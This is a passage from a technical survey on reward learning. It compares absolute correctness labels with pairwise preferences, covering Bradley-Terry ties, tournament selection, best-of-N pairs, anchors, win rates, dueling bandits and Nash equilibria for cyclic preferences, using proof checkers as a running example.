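and the remaining probability goes to a tie. The threshold α represents the smallest difference a judge can notice, and setting it to zero gives the Bradley-Terry model. Chen and colleagues set α to log 3, so that two equally good responses tie half the time and each wins a quarter of the time. Training on a win then widens the gap between two rewards, while training on a tie pulls it towards zero. With this model, they could add the near-ties without making the translations worse. *Reward Lightning* (2026), on video generation, likewise reports that a Bradley-Terry reward model often gave tied videos sizeable reward gaps, which a loss with an explicit tie outcome brought close to zero.

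Reporting a tie shows that two responses are equal, but not whether both are right or both are wrong. A judge could report those two cases separately, but that would amount to giving absolute labels.

### Why the pairs are not independent

A slate of nine responses has nine labels and 36 pairs, but the comparisons contain no information beyond the nine labels. If y₁ beats y₂, and y₂ ties with y₃, then y₁ must beat y₃. Six independent comparisons, each with three possible results, could come out in 3⁶ = 729 ways. The six comparisons among four proofs can come out in only 15 ways, because two of the 16 possible sets of labels give the same result. In a slate of k responses, one wrong label also affects all k − 1 pairs that include that response.

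A developer who treats the pairs as separate data therefore overestimates how much evidence there is. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI trained the reward model for InstructGPT on people's rankings of four to nine responses per prompt. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted: it fitted the training examples closely but did worse on new ones. They instead kept all the pairs from a prompt in the same training step and averaged their losses. Averaging also stops a prompt with nine responses from counting six times as much as a prompt with four.

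Even a full set of comparisons may not reduce the number of prompts a learner needs. *Active Learning with Label Comparisons* (2022) proves that, in some cases, a learner given every comparison among k possible answers needs as many examples as one given only the best answer.

### Learning to choose from a new slate

Hanneke and colleagues use the conversion in a theory of how a system can learn to choose a correct response. Their learner starts with m labelled training slates, each with k responses from the same policy. It also has a reward class, a set of possible reward functions that includes the true one. Each function in the class gives every response a 1 or a 0.

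The learner then receives a new prompt with k new responses and no labels, and must pick a correct one. It must succeed with probability at least 1 − ε, unless the training data is too unrepresentative, which may happen with probability at most δ. The policy's pass rate must be at least γ on essentially every prompt, because the learner can only choose among the responses the policy generates. The theory concerns a learner that has a verifier's labels in training but not at this stage. If a proof checker were available here, the learner could check all k proofs.

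Hanneke and colleagues show that learning the true reward function from the labels, then picking a response that it scores as 1, can fail even when choosing correctly is easy. Suppose every prompt has 101 possible answers, numbered from 1 to 101, and all answers up to some cutoff are correct. The cutoff varies unpredictably from prompt to prompt, so the training data can't help predict it for a new prompt. If the policy generates only the last correct answer and the first incorrect one, a learned rule that assigns 1s and 0s usually can't separate them. Even the best such rule, with ties broken at random, picks correctly only 50.5% of the time. A learner that compares the two candidates can always succeed by choosing the lower number. Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether learning a reward with more than two values would avoid the problem in general.

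Their own method learns to compare. For any reward function r, they define a comparison function g with three possible values:

- g(x, y, y′) = 0 if y is correct and y′ is incorrect
- g(x, y, y′) = 1 if y is incorrect and y′ is correct
- g(x, y, y′) is undefined if both are correct or both are incorrect.

They call this a partial function because it is undefined for ties. To get training data for it, the learner draws one random pair from each slate, computes g from the two labels, and discards the pair if g is undefined. Using only one pair per slate keeps the pairs independent, because the slates are independent of one another, but it leaves much of the data unused. At a pass rate of 0.25, for example, 1,000 slates of four responses contain 4,000 labels but yield only about 375 usable comparisons.

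The learner uses these comparisons to train a comparator, a function that picks a winner from any pair. Its choice between tied responses can be arbitrary, since it never trained on ties. To choose from a new slate, the learner compares every pair, gives the winner of each a point and returns the response with the most points, choosing at random if several have the same top score.

### Why the response with the most wins is correct

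Suppose the slate contains at least one correct response and b incorrect ones, and the comparator always prefers a correct response to an incorrect one. Each correct response beats all b incorrect ones, so it has at least b wins. Each incorrect response can beat only the other incorrect ones, so it has at most b − 1 wins. Every response with the most wins is therefore correct.

This holds however the comparator breaks ties, and its choices between bad responses don't have to be consistent with any ranking. In the slate with labels (1, 0, 0, 0), y₁ has three wins and no other proof can have more than two, even if the comparator prefers y₂ to y₃, y₃ to y₄ and y₄ to y₂.

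But the guaranteed lead is only one win, so a single mistake on a mixed pair can erase it. Suppose the comparator wrongly prefers y₂ to y₁ and breaks ties at random. Then y₁ has two wins, while y₂ has one and gains another for each of y₃ and y₄ that it beats. Averaged over the eight possible outcomes of the three ties, the chance of returning y₁ drops from 100% to one in three.

The method also fails if no response is good, because the learner still returns the one with the most wins. Nothing in the comparisons reveals this failure, though running a proof checker on the winner would expose it.

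Hanneke and colleagues split the permitted error ε between the two risks. They first make k large enough that the probability of a slate with no good response is at most ε/2; k ≥ (1/γ) log(2/ε) is enough. They then train the comparator until the chance that a random pair is mixed and the comparator gets it wrong is at most ε/(k(k − 1)). Adding this up over all k(k − 1)/2 pairs gives a probability of at most ε/2 that the comparator gets at least one mixed pair wrong. The pairs don't need to be independent for this, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

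For example, if γ is 0.25 and ε is 0.1, the slate needs 12 responses. That makes 66 pairs to get right, so the comparator may err on a mixed pair at most about once in every 1,320 random pairs.

### Fewer comparisons

If the comparator is always right on mixed pairs, a knockout tournament can replace a full one. A good response can lose only to another good response, so the winner is good if any response is. A knockout among k responses needs only k − 1 comparisons, so a slate of 12 takes 11 instead of the 66 in a full tournament. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) uses a knockout to choose among a language model's solutions, with a majority vote deciding each match. The paper reports that a strong solution can be eliminated early after a difficult draw, but that this was rarely a problem in practice.

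When the comparator makes mistakes, a full tournament can be more reliable than a knockout. Suppose the comparator gets each mixed pair wrong 10% of the time, independently, and breaks ties at random. With one good response among four, a knockout returns it with probability 0.9² = 81%. A full tournament, which counts wins over all six pairs, also gives exactly 81%, so the three extra comparisons don't help. With one good response among sixteen, the knockout's success rate falls to 0.9⁴ ≈ 66%, because the good response must win four matches in a row. In a full tournament, it wins 13.5 of its 15 comparisons on average, and each bad response wins about 7.1, so the good response usually finishes first despite an error or two.

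Intermediate methods are also possible. *Provable Scaling Laws for the Test-Time Compute of Large Language Models* (2024) tests a league in which each candidate is compared with only a sample of the others, and a knockout that repeats each comparison with the candidates reordered in the prompt. *Joint Consistency* (2026) describes several ways to turn comparisons into a ranking, including the Bradley-Terry model and Copeland's method, which counts wins and losses.

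### What a learner can and cannot learn

In their main theorem, Hanneke and colleagues determine exactly which reward classes allow a learner to succeed with finite training data and a finite slate. The condition depends on a quantity they call the alignment dimension.

In a set of d response pairs, where both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, there are 2ᵈ ways to label one response in each pair correct and the other incorrect. If every labelling agrees with some reward function in the class, we can't infer the labels of some pairs from those of the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which such a set exists. In the example with numbered answers, it is zero because a higher-numbered answer is never correct when a lower-numbered one is incorrect.

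The theorem states that a learner can succeed if and only if the alignment dimension is finite. The tournament proves that a finite dimension is enough. It needs a number of training slates on the order of

(k²/ε)(d + log(1/δ))

apart from logarithmic factors, where d is now the alignment dimension.

To prove that a finite dimension is also necessary, Hanneke and colleagues construct a case in which training is almost useless. Suppose the class contains d such pairs, with d at least 4mk². The policy generates only responses from these pairs, and a coin toss decides which response in each pair is correct. The m training slates contain mk responses in total, so the learner sees the results of at most mk of the d coin tosses. A new slate of k responses avoids every revealed pair with probability at least 1 − mk²/d, which is at least ¾. When it does, any response the learner chooses is wrong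 with probability ½. Averaged over the coin tosses, the learner therefore fails with probability at least ¾ × ½ = ⅜, so there must be a reward function for which it fails at least that often. If the dimension is infinite, the class contains enough pairs for this construction however large m and k are.

The second half of the theorem applies to any learner, including one that uses every absolute label directly. If no method based on comparisons can learn to choose from a reward class, then no method based on the original labels can either. So converting labels into comparisons doesn't reduce what is learnable when the task is to choose one correct response from a slate that contains one. It may still require more slates, since Hanneke and colleagues don't claim that their figure is the smallest possible.

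### Which reward the best-of-N pairs teach

Developers who convert rewards into preferences often sample N responses and keep just one pair. The chosen response is the best of the N, and the rejected response is either the worst or a random one of the others. In *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) ask what reward function a Bradley-Terry model learns from such pairs. They assume that a hidden true reward decides which response is best and that no two different responses have the same reward.

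The answer is simplest if the rejected response comes from a separate draw instead of the same slate. For best-against-random pairs, the model learns

r(x, y) = log(P_best(y | x) / P_base(y | x)) + c(x)

where P_base is the probability that the policy generates y, P_best is the probability that y is the best of N responses, and c(x) can be any number that depends only on the prompt. Let F be the fraction of the policy's responses that score no higher than y. If each individual response is rare, the formula is approximately

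r(x, y) = (N − 1) log F + c(x).

For best-against-worst pairs, with the worst response also from a separate slate, log F becomes log(F/(1 − F)).

The learned reward ranks responses correctly, but the gap between two responses depends on their percentiles, not on how much better one is than the other. The learned rewards of a response at the 90th percentile and one at the median differ by about 0.59 when N is 2 and by about 4.1 when N is 8, whether their true marks were 9 and 8 or 9 and 2. The constant c(x) also removes any information about whether one prompt's responses are better than another's.

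In practice, both responses come from the same slate, and the chosen one always has the higher true reward. A Bradley-Terry model can then keep reducing its loss by widening the gap between the rewards it assigns them, so no finite rewards minimise the loss unless the rewards are bounded. Separate draws avoid this because the rejected response occasionally has the higher true reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the model's rewards are bounded and its class of reward functions is convex, the usual methods approach the formulas for separate draws as N grows. The difference shrinks in proportion to 1/(N − 1) for best-against-random pairs and exponentially for best-against-worst pairs.

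A proof checker's labels violate the assumption that there are no ties. With those labels, the best and worst responses form a mixed pair whenever the slate contains one. A larger N makes a mixed pair more likely, but the pair still consists of one correct and one incorrect response. At a pass rate of 0.25, the chance of a mixed pair rises from 37.5% at N = 2 to 90% at N = 8.

### Why a larger N need not help

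When rewards have many values, a larger N widens the gaps between learned rewards, so a given estimation error is less likely to put two responses in the wrong order. But it also concentrates the data on a few comparisons. With a very large N, nearly every best-against-random pair includes the top response, and nearly every best-against-worst pair compares the top response with the bottom one. These pairs provide little evidence about the order of the responses in between.

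Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a larger N is more useful when there are few pairs to train on. In a simulation with separately drawn rejected responses, N = 2 was at least as accurate as larger values with 8,192 or more pairs, and at 131,072 pairs it was up to ten percentage points more accurate than N = 8. They also trained reward models on responses to prompts from UltraFeedback, a collection of varied requests, treating another reward model's scores as the truth. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, but required generating twice as many responses. With more data, smaller values of N caught up with larger ones but didn't overtake them.

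The learned gap between two responses also depends on the policy that generates the responses, because the gap grows with the share of other responses that fall between them. On a safety dataset, Pukdee and colleagues improved accuracy by including more low-scoring responses and reduced it by including more high-scoring ones. They suggest that mediocre responses help separate harmful responses from acceptable ones.

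Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Sweet Spot*, found a similar limit when they trained policies on such pairs with DPO. They scored the responses to each prompt with a reward model and paired the best with the worst. As they raised the number of responses per prompt from 5 to 200, results on AlpacaEval 2, a test of how well models follow instructions, fluctuated or declined.

They then tried all 21 pairings of seven points in the distribution of scores, from the minimum to the maximum. The best rejected response was usually about two standard deviations below the mean, rather than the lowest-scoring one. For one Llama 3 model, pairing it with a chosen response two standard deviations above the mean gave a win rate of 48.2%, about three points more than the usual method. Pairs whose scores were too close did much worse. When the same chosen response was paired with a rejected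 one that was one standard deviation above the mean, the win rate was 34.6%.

Best-against-worst pairs also gave the lowest training loss, which Xiao and colleagues say may be a sign of overfitting. Errors in the reward model may also have contributed, since picking the highest and lowest of 200 scores tends to select responses that the model has scored wrongly. To address this, they used the best of all the responses as the chosen one and the worst of only five as the rejected one. Performance then improved, up to a point, as the number of responses grew.

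## Turning comparisons into absolute scores

A comparison shows which of two responses is better but not how good either one is. A method that turns comparisons into scores must therefore get that absolute level from another source or do without it. Developers can fit hidden scores to the results, compare every response with one of known quality, or count how often each response wins. If preferences are circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can match them, and the learner needs a different goal.

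### Fitting hidden scores

Under the Bradley-Terry model, which most reward models use, the hidden scores r(x, y) and r(x, y′) determine the chance that y beats y′:

P(y beats y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A lead of log 3, or about 1.1, gives a 75% chance of winning, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. To fit the scores, a developer minimises the average Bradley-Terry loss, −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winner of a comparison and y_l the loser. If one response beats another in 75 comparisons out of 100, this loss is lowest when the first response's score is log 3 higher.

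Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, describe the assumptions about annotators behind the Bradley-Terry formula. Every response has one true score, and each annotator adds a personal bias to the score of each response and picks the response with the higher total. If the difference between an annotator's biases for the two responses follows a logistic distribution, instead of the Thurstone model's normal distribution, the share of annotators who prefer y is exactly the Bradley-Terry probability.

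Reward models also have very little data for each score. On Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models, the Bradley-Terry model estimates 130 scores from more than 1.7 million comparisons. In reward modelling, each response usually appears in only one comparison, so N responses give N/2 comparisons. Estimating N unrelated scores would take at least on the order of N log N. Fitting is possible only because the reward model predicts scores from the text, so evidence about one response also applies to similar ones. Sun and colleagues prove that the estimated score differences approach the true ones with enough data, if the true reward varies smoothly. The estimates are least reliable for lopsided pairs. Raising a win probability from 99% to 99.9% raises the score difference from 4.6 to 6.9, so a small error in such a probability causes a large error in the score difference.

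The formula contains only differences. If a developer adds the same constant c(x) to the score of every response to a prompt, then

(r(x, y) + c(x)) − (r(x, y′) + c(x)) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′),

and every predicted probability stays the same. Scores of 2, 1 and −1 fit the data exactly as well as scores of 102, 101 and 99. Suppose the developer treats every response with a positive score as correct. Adding 100 to the scores makes all three responses correct, and subtracting 100 makes all three incorrect, but the fit doesn't change. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt therefore can't reveal a threshold for correctness, however many the developer collects. A trained reward model does return a definite number, but nothing in its training loss fixes the level of that number.

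Comparing responses to different prompts would remove some of this freedom, because it links the scores on one prompt to the scores on another. With enough of these comparisons, only one unknown constant remains for the whole dataset. Sun and colleagues find nothing in the theory that rules out such comparisons. They prove that, under certain assumptions about how scores vary, annotators judge these pairs more accurately on average because the gaps in quality tend to be wider. The proof assumes that accuracy depends only on the size of the gap, which seems doubtful if an annotator has to decide whether a poem is better as a poem than a contract summary is as a summary.

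### What the missing constant does to training

The constant carries no information about preferences, but it can still affect training, as Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) show in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*. They examine proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then the default reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF. PPO raises or lowers the probability of a response according to its advantage,

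A(x, y) = r(x, y) − V(x),

where V(x) is a learned estimate of the policy's average reward on the prompt. Suppose two responses have scores of 2 and 1, and V(x) is 1.5. The advantages are 0.5 and −0.5, so PPO makes the first response more likely and the second less likely. Now add 10 to both scores. The new reward model fits the comparisons equally well, but until V(x) catches up, the advantages are 10.5 and 9.5, and PPO pushes both responses up.

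If PPO could average over every possible response, the extra 10 would cancel in its basic update, because the responses' probabilities add up to 1 and can't all rise together. But training uses a small sample of responses, so the extra 10 adds noise. PPO also limits the size of each update differently for positive and negative advantages, so the extra 10 can change the limit by changing an advantage's sign.

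The alternative that Wu and colleagues propose, P3O, samples two responses and replaces the advantage with the difference between their rewards. Apart from a weighting factor and a limit on the size of each step, it changes the model's parameters in the direction

(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)) ∇ log(π(y₁ | x)/π(y₂ | x)),

where ∇ denotes the direction that increases the quantity after it fastest. If y₁ has the higher reward, the update makes y₁ more likely relative to y₂. The constant cancels in the first bracket. Wu and colleagues prove that P3O and DPO make the same updates for any two reward functions that differ only by a constant on each prompt, and that PPO doesn't if V starts from the same values.

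When GPT-4 compared responses from models trained on requests for help, it preferred P3O's to PPO's 57.0% of the time. This doesn't show how much the constant matters by itself, because P3O also doesn't use V and updates the policy on whole responses, while PPO works token by token.

### When the order is enough

Best-of-N sampling selects the response with the highest score, whatever the level of the scores or the gaps between them. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 select the same response as scores of 900, 5 and −40. Sun and colleagues call the relevant property order consistency, which means that of any two responses, the one with the higher true reward also has the higher learned score. They argue that fitting a Bradley-Terry model is a harder task than necessary, because it involves predicting the probability of each comparison's result as well as the winner.

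The gaps between rewards also matter when choosing between policies that produce a mixture of good and bad responses. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (Wang, Liu and Jin, 2023) gives an example with three outcomes, where the best always beats the middle one and both always beat the worst. One policy produces the best or the worst outcome with equal probability, and another always produces the middle one. The same comparisons are consistent with rewards that make either policy better. If the rewards are 1, 0 and −0.5, the first policy is better, with an average of 0.25. If they are 0.5, 0 and −1, its average is −0.25 and it is worse.

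Noisy comparisons provide evidence about the gaps in reward, but only if the developer knows how a gap translates into a win rate. Suppose the best outcome beats the middle one 70% of the time, the middle beats the worst 80% of the time, and the best beats the worst 90.3% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits these figures with scores of 0.847, 0 and −1.386. Wang and colleagues construct another formula, in which the win rate rises linearly for small gaps, and it fits equally well with scores of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. A policy that produces the best outcome 61% of the time and the worst 39% of the time has an average score of about −0.02 under Bradley-Terry and 0.005 under the other formula. It is therefore worse than always producing the middle outcome under the first formula, but better under the second.

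This problem doesn't arise with correctness labels on a single theorem. There are only two possible rewards, so a policy with a higher pass rate has a higher average reward, whatever the gap between the two rewards. The only thing still missing is the absolute level of the rewards.

### Comparing with an anchor

An anchor is a response of known quality that every other response is compared with. For the theorem about B ∧ A, the failed proof `h` could serve as the anchor. What we learn from comparing a new proof with `h` depends on how the judge handles ties.

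| How the judge treats two invalid proofs | Result for a valid proof | Result for an invalid proof |
|---|---|---|
| Reports a tie | Wins | Ties |
| Tosses a coin | Wins | Wins half the time |
| Prefers the shorter proof | Wins | Wins if it is shorter than the anchor |

If the judge reports ties, the conversion is exact, because a win over the anchor becomes a label of 1 and a tie becomes 0. A slate of k responses needs k comparisons, the same as the number of absolute labels. Comparing each response with the anchor also distinguishes a slate of four failed proofs from a slate of four successful ones, which the six possible comparisons within a slate cannot do.

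If the judge tosses a coin, one win proves little, but repetition helps because an invalid proof has only a 1/128 chance (less than 1%) of winning seven comparisons in a row. If the judge consistently prefers shorter proofs, a short invalid proof wins every time, so repetition doesn't help.

In theorem proving, an invalid anchor is easy to supply, since an empty file will do. A valid anchor would also work, because valid proofs would tie with it and invalid ones would lose, but the developer would need to have proved the theorem already.

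The anchor is already known to be invalid, which is the kind of information that ordinary comparisons lack. The judge must also recognise that two very different invalid proofs are equally invalid, which it can hardly do without checking each one. With a proof checker, comparing a proof with an invalid anchor is therefore a roundabout way of checking the proof. Anchors are more useful when people judge something like poetry, which they often find easier to compare than to score. But one anchor marks only one point on the scale, so poems that are all better than it may still differ greatly in quality.

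### The cost of an anchor when judgements are noisy

Wang and colleagues build a general method on this idea. It lets a developer train on comparisons with any standard reinforcement learning algorithm that tolerates small errors in its rewards. The anchor, y₀, comes from a random policy, and nobody needs to know how good it is. The method starts with a class of possible reward functions and discards those that the comparisons contradict. When the algorithm asks for the reward of a new response y, the method proceeds as follows:

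1. If the remaining reward functions nearly agree on how far y is above or below y₀, it returns that difference without consulting anyone.
2. Otherwise, it asks people to compare y with y₀ many times and converts the share of wins into a score. Under the Bradley-Terry model, 75 wins out of 100 become a score of 1.1.
3. It then discards the reward functions that don't fit the new result.

The algorithm therefore trains on rewards measured relative to y₀. The unknown quality of y₀ shifts all of these rewards equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. A developer would need to know it, though, to judge whether the best policy is good enough to use.

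Wang and colleagues prove that the algorithm needs no more responses than it would with the true rewards. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of comparisons is at most on the order of

d²/(α²g²)

where d measures the complexity of the reward class, g is the error in the rewards that the algorithm tolerates, and α is the smallest slope of the curve that turns score differences into win probabilities. The number of responses in training doesn't appear, because the method stops asking people once the remaining reward functions agree. If people had to compare every response with the anchor, their work would grow with the length of training. Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences may be no harder than learning from rewards.

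That conclusion depends heavily on α. The Bradley-Terry curve flattens as the gap between two responses widens, so the size of the gap is hard to estimate when the result is nearly certain. If rewards differ by at most 1, the factor 1/α² is about 26, but if they can differ by 5, it is about 23,000. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can grow exponentially with the range of the rewards and conjecture that a finer analysis could avoid this. The guarantee also excludes judges that never make mistakes. For them α is zero, because a response that always beats the anchor could be ahead by any amount. A proof checker is such a judge, but its labels have only two values, so one comparison with an invalid anchor is enough to recover the label.

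Under the usual extension of the Bradley-Terry model to rankings, ranking K responses at once can replace up to K/2 separate comparisons. But to reach that maximum, a person would have to rank many copies of the same two responses and judge each pair of copies independently, which Wang and colleagues consider improbable.

### Win rates against the policy's own responses

A learner without an anchor can compare each response with others from the same policy. Let w(y) be the probability that y beats a randomly sampled response, with a tie counting as half a win. If the policy's pass rate is p, a valid proof beats the invalid opponents, a fraction 1 − p of the total, and ties with the rest. An invalid proof ties with the invalid opponents and loses to the valid ones. Their win rates are therefore

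w(valid) = (1 − p) + p/2 = 1 − p/2

w(invalid) = (1 − p)/2.

| Pass rate p | Win rate of a valid proof | Win rate of an invalid proof | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

The gap is always 0.5, so the win rate ranks valid proofs above invalid ones by the same margin on easy and hard theorems. The level drifts, however. A valid proof from a policy that nearly always succeeds has a win rate of 0.55, not far above the 0.495 of an invalid proof from a policy that nearly always fails. One formula covers both kinds of proof:

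w(y) = ½ + (r(x, y) − p)/2.

The win rate measures how far a response's reward is above or below the policy's average. Its average over the policy's own responses is always ½, so a developer who watched only this average would see no progress even if training raised the pass rate from 0.01 to 0.9.

Exact win rates would still separate valid from invalid proofs whenever the policy produces both, since valid proofs have win rates above ½ and invalid ones below it. In practice, the learner estimates win rates by comparing each proof with a few others. At a pass rate of 0.01, a slate of eight proofs contains no valid one 92% of the time. Every proof in such a slate has an estimated win rate of exactly ½, as does every proof in a slate of eight valid ones, so these estimates don't distinguish the two cases. The learner could recover the labels from r(x, y) = 2w(y) + p − 1 if it knew the pass rate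 p, but p is an average of absolute rewards.

A response's win rate also depends on the other responses in the slate. In the slate with labels (1, 0, 0, 0), each failed proof loses to y₁ and ties with the other two, for a win rate of one third. If another failed proof replaces y₁, the same three proofs each have a win rate of one half.

Sun and colleagues propose a reward model that learns win rates from individual responses instead of pairs. They label each response as a winner or a loser, train an ordinary classifier on these labels, and use the log-odds of the win rate w, log(w/(1 − w)), as the score. This score preserves the order of the win rates but not the constant gap between valid and invalid proofs. If coin tosses settle the ties, a valid proof scores about 5.3 higher than an invalid one at a pass rate of 0.01 and 3.1 higher at 0.9.

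### Learning the best option from duels

Win rates are often enough when the learner only has to find the best option. *Reducing Dueling Bandits to Cardinal Bandits* (Ailon, Karnin and Joachims, 2014) shows this for bandit problems, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards. In the standard version, the learner sees the reward of the option it chose. In the dueling version, it chooses two options and sees only which one wins. A learner's regret is the total reward it loses over T rounds compared with always choosing the best option. Both choices in a duel count equally towards regret, so the learner should end up choosing the best option both times.

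In Ailon and colleagues' model, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and an option with reward v beats an opponent with reward u with probability (1 + v − u)/2. When every reward is either 0 or 1, this is the rule that counts a tie as half a win. If the opponent is drawn from a fixed distribution with average reward μ′, an option with average reward μ wins with probability (1 + μ − μ′)/2. This is μ halved and shifted by a constant, so a standard bandit algorithm can treat wins as rewards. But if the opponent improves, μ′ rises and the same option wins less often.

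Their first algorithm, Doubler, deals with this by holding the opponent's strategy fixed for periods that double in length. In each period, a standard algorithm chooses the second option and receives 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. Doubler draws the first option, the opponent, at random from the choices the standard algorithm made in the previous period. If the standard algorithm's regret grows like log T, Doubler's grows at most like (log T)². If the standard algorithm's regret grows like √T, Doubler's is larger by at most a constant factor.

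For a limited number of options, another algorithm, MultiSBM, avoids the extra logarithm. It runs a separate copy of the standard algorithm for each possible opponent, so each copy always compares options against the same opponent. In a third algorithm, Sparring, two copies each choose an option, and the copy whose option wins gets the reward. Ailon and colleagues couldn't prove a bound for Sparring with random rewards, but it had the lowest regret in all 16 of their simulated scenarios, each with six options. They also note that an algorithm for duels can solve the standard problem with at most twice the regret. Finding the best option is therefore as easy from duels as from rewards, up to modest factors.

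A simpler conversion treats each pair as one action and trains the learner to maximise the first option's margin of victory. This fails because the largest margin comes from matching the best option with the worst, so the learner would keep choosing the worst as the second option. *A Theoretical Framework for Partially Observed Reward-States in RLHF* (2024) proves that the regret from this approach grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

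These results assume that hidden rewards determine the duels. *Versatile Dueling Bandits* (2022) extends Ailon and colleagues' reduction to more general duels.

### When preferences run in a circle

A group of people can have circular preferences even if each person is perfectly consistent. Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, give the example of an assistant that suggests how to spend a Sunday. Response A recommends outdoor activities, B a book and C television. Suppose three equally large groups rank them as follows:

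- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B.

Preferences can form a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors. For example, two thirds of people might prefer response A to B, two thirds B to C, and two thirds C to A. No scores can reproduce these preferences, since A's score would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, a Bradley-Terry model gives all three responses the same score and predicts that either response in a pair is equally likely to be preferred.

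Each response still has an average win rate, but it changes as the policy changes. If the policy mostly produces A, C has the highest win rate. Training then shifts the policy towards C, which gives B the highest win rate, and then towards B, which gives A the highest.

Christiano's answer is to treat the comparison as the payoff of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player chooses a policy, and the payoff to the first is the probability that its response wins, minus ½. In the Sunday example, a policy that produces A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c has these payoffs:

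- (c − b)/6 against an opponent that always plays A
- (a − c)/6 against one that always plays B
- (b − a)/6 against one that always plays C.

The payoffs add up to zero, so at least one is negative unless a, b and c are all equal. Choosing each response a third of the time is the minimax solution, meaning it has the best possible worst-case win rate, which is 50%. A policy that always produced A would lose two thirds of its comparisons with C.

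The solution can give the options unequal probabilities. If A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time and C beats A 70% of the time, the probabilities are 1/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 4/7 for C. C has the highest probability because it usually beats A, which would otherwise put B at a large disadvantage.

If the comparisons come from scores, so that C(a, a′) = V(a) − V(a′), the game's solution is to choose the action with the highest V. Minimax therefore extends ordinary reward maximisation to cases where no scores exist. To train towards the minimax solution, Christiano suggests sampling both players' actions from the current model and adjusting the model to improve the first action while treating the second as fixed. If this process converges, it converges to the minimax solution.

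Christiano writes that minimax is the only solution that could be sensible if preferences come as comparisons, but he is less confident that it is sensible. His main argument is that no alternative reliably outperforms an action in the solution, because there is always some plausible opponent against which the action does better. But the solution can be no better than the available actions. If every proof the policy can produce is invalid, all comparisons are ties and every policy is a solution.

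### Training towards an equilibrium

Munos and colleagues developed a method with the same goal for language models, called Nash learning from human feedback. Raheja and Pochhi define the goal as finding a policy π* that wins at least as often as it loses against every other policy. Two copies of π* form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither player can gain by changing its policy.

Wang and colleagues show how to find such a policy with existing reinforcement learning algorithms. If the comparison depends only on how each attempt ends, two copies of an algorithm can train against each other, with a reward of 1 for the winner and 0 for the loser, much as in Sparring. The algorithm must handle rewards that change from round to round, because its opponent keeps changing. If its regret over K rounds is at most β√K, then 16β²/ε² rounds are enough to get within ε of the equilibrium. Every round uses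 a new comparison, so the human work grows with the length of training, unlike in the method with hidden scores and an anchor.

Even with this guarantee, the last policy in training may be poor. In rock-paper-scissors, two learners can cycle through the three moves forever while the average of all their past policies approaches the equilibrium. For a language model, using that average would mean storing many versions of the model and picking one at random for each request. Munos and colleagues' algorithm and several later ones avoid the cycling by penalising each player for moving away from a fixed reference policy. According to Liu and colleagues, the penalty changes the game, so the resulting policy may win less than half the time against some opponents.

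COMAL keeps the penalty, but each time it solves the game with the penalty, it makes the solution the new reference policy and repeats. Liu and colleagues prove that no step takes the policy further from the equilibrium of the original game, and that the policies converge to an exact equilibrium even if each round's solution is only approximate. In a synthetic game with three responses, COMAL was the only one of the five methods they plotted that reached the equilibrium.

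The proof assumes an equilibrium that gives some probability to every response the initial policy can produce. In an equilibrium, each response with positive probability must win half the time against the equilibrium policy. A language model gives some probability to almost any text, so the assumption would require even gibberish to win half the time. The assumption holds for rock-paper-scissors, but it fails when the initial policy can produce both valid and invalid proofs of a theorem, because an equilibrium policy would never produce the invalid ones.

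Liu and colleagues also trained two language models on UltraFeedback prompts. Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with COMAL won at least 60.2% of comparisons against the same model trained with each competing method, and Qwen2.5-7B trained with COMAL won at least 56.8%. The preference oracle judged these comparisons, and COMAL trains on the same kind of comparison. The results are therefore good evidence that COMAL optimises the comparisons it receives, but weaker evidence that people would prefer the trained models' responses.

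## Why a proof checker favours absolute rewards

Fitted scores, anchors and equilibria are all for developers whose judges can only compare responses. A proof checker grades each proof separately, so a developer who has one could skip these methods and train on its verdicts. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) also uses absolute rewards in its theory. The learner receives prompts and can request rewards for up to N responses to each one.

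They give two reasons for using absolute rewards and letting N exceed two. One is mathematical: a proof that no learner can beat some limit is stronger if it covers learners that see more than two rewards per prompt. The other is that absolute rewards are "a more realistic model" of learning from a strong verifier such as a proof checker. They state this in half a sentence. A fuller version of the argument needs roughly four premises:

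1. The reasons for asking people to compare responses don't apply to a proof checker.
2. A proof checker grades responses one at a time, so a comparison costs two checks and then discards part of what they found.
3. Developers want valid proofs, and validity is a threshold that a response either meets or misses.
4. Valid proofs may be rare, so the learner needs many responses to each prompt.

The conclusion is that a learner taught by a proof checker should be modelled as receiving absolute rewards on many responses.

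Hanneke and colleagues also assume absolute labels on many responses, but for different reasons. They note that rewards of 1 and 0 exactly match those in reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. They use slates of several responses partly because a slate probably contains a good one, and partly because their proof requires the training slates to resemble those the learner receives later. They leave learning from real preferences, where rewards can take any value between 0 and 1, as a harder open problem.

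### Reasons for comparing that don't apply

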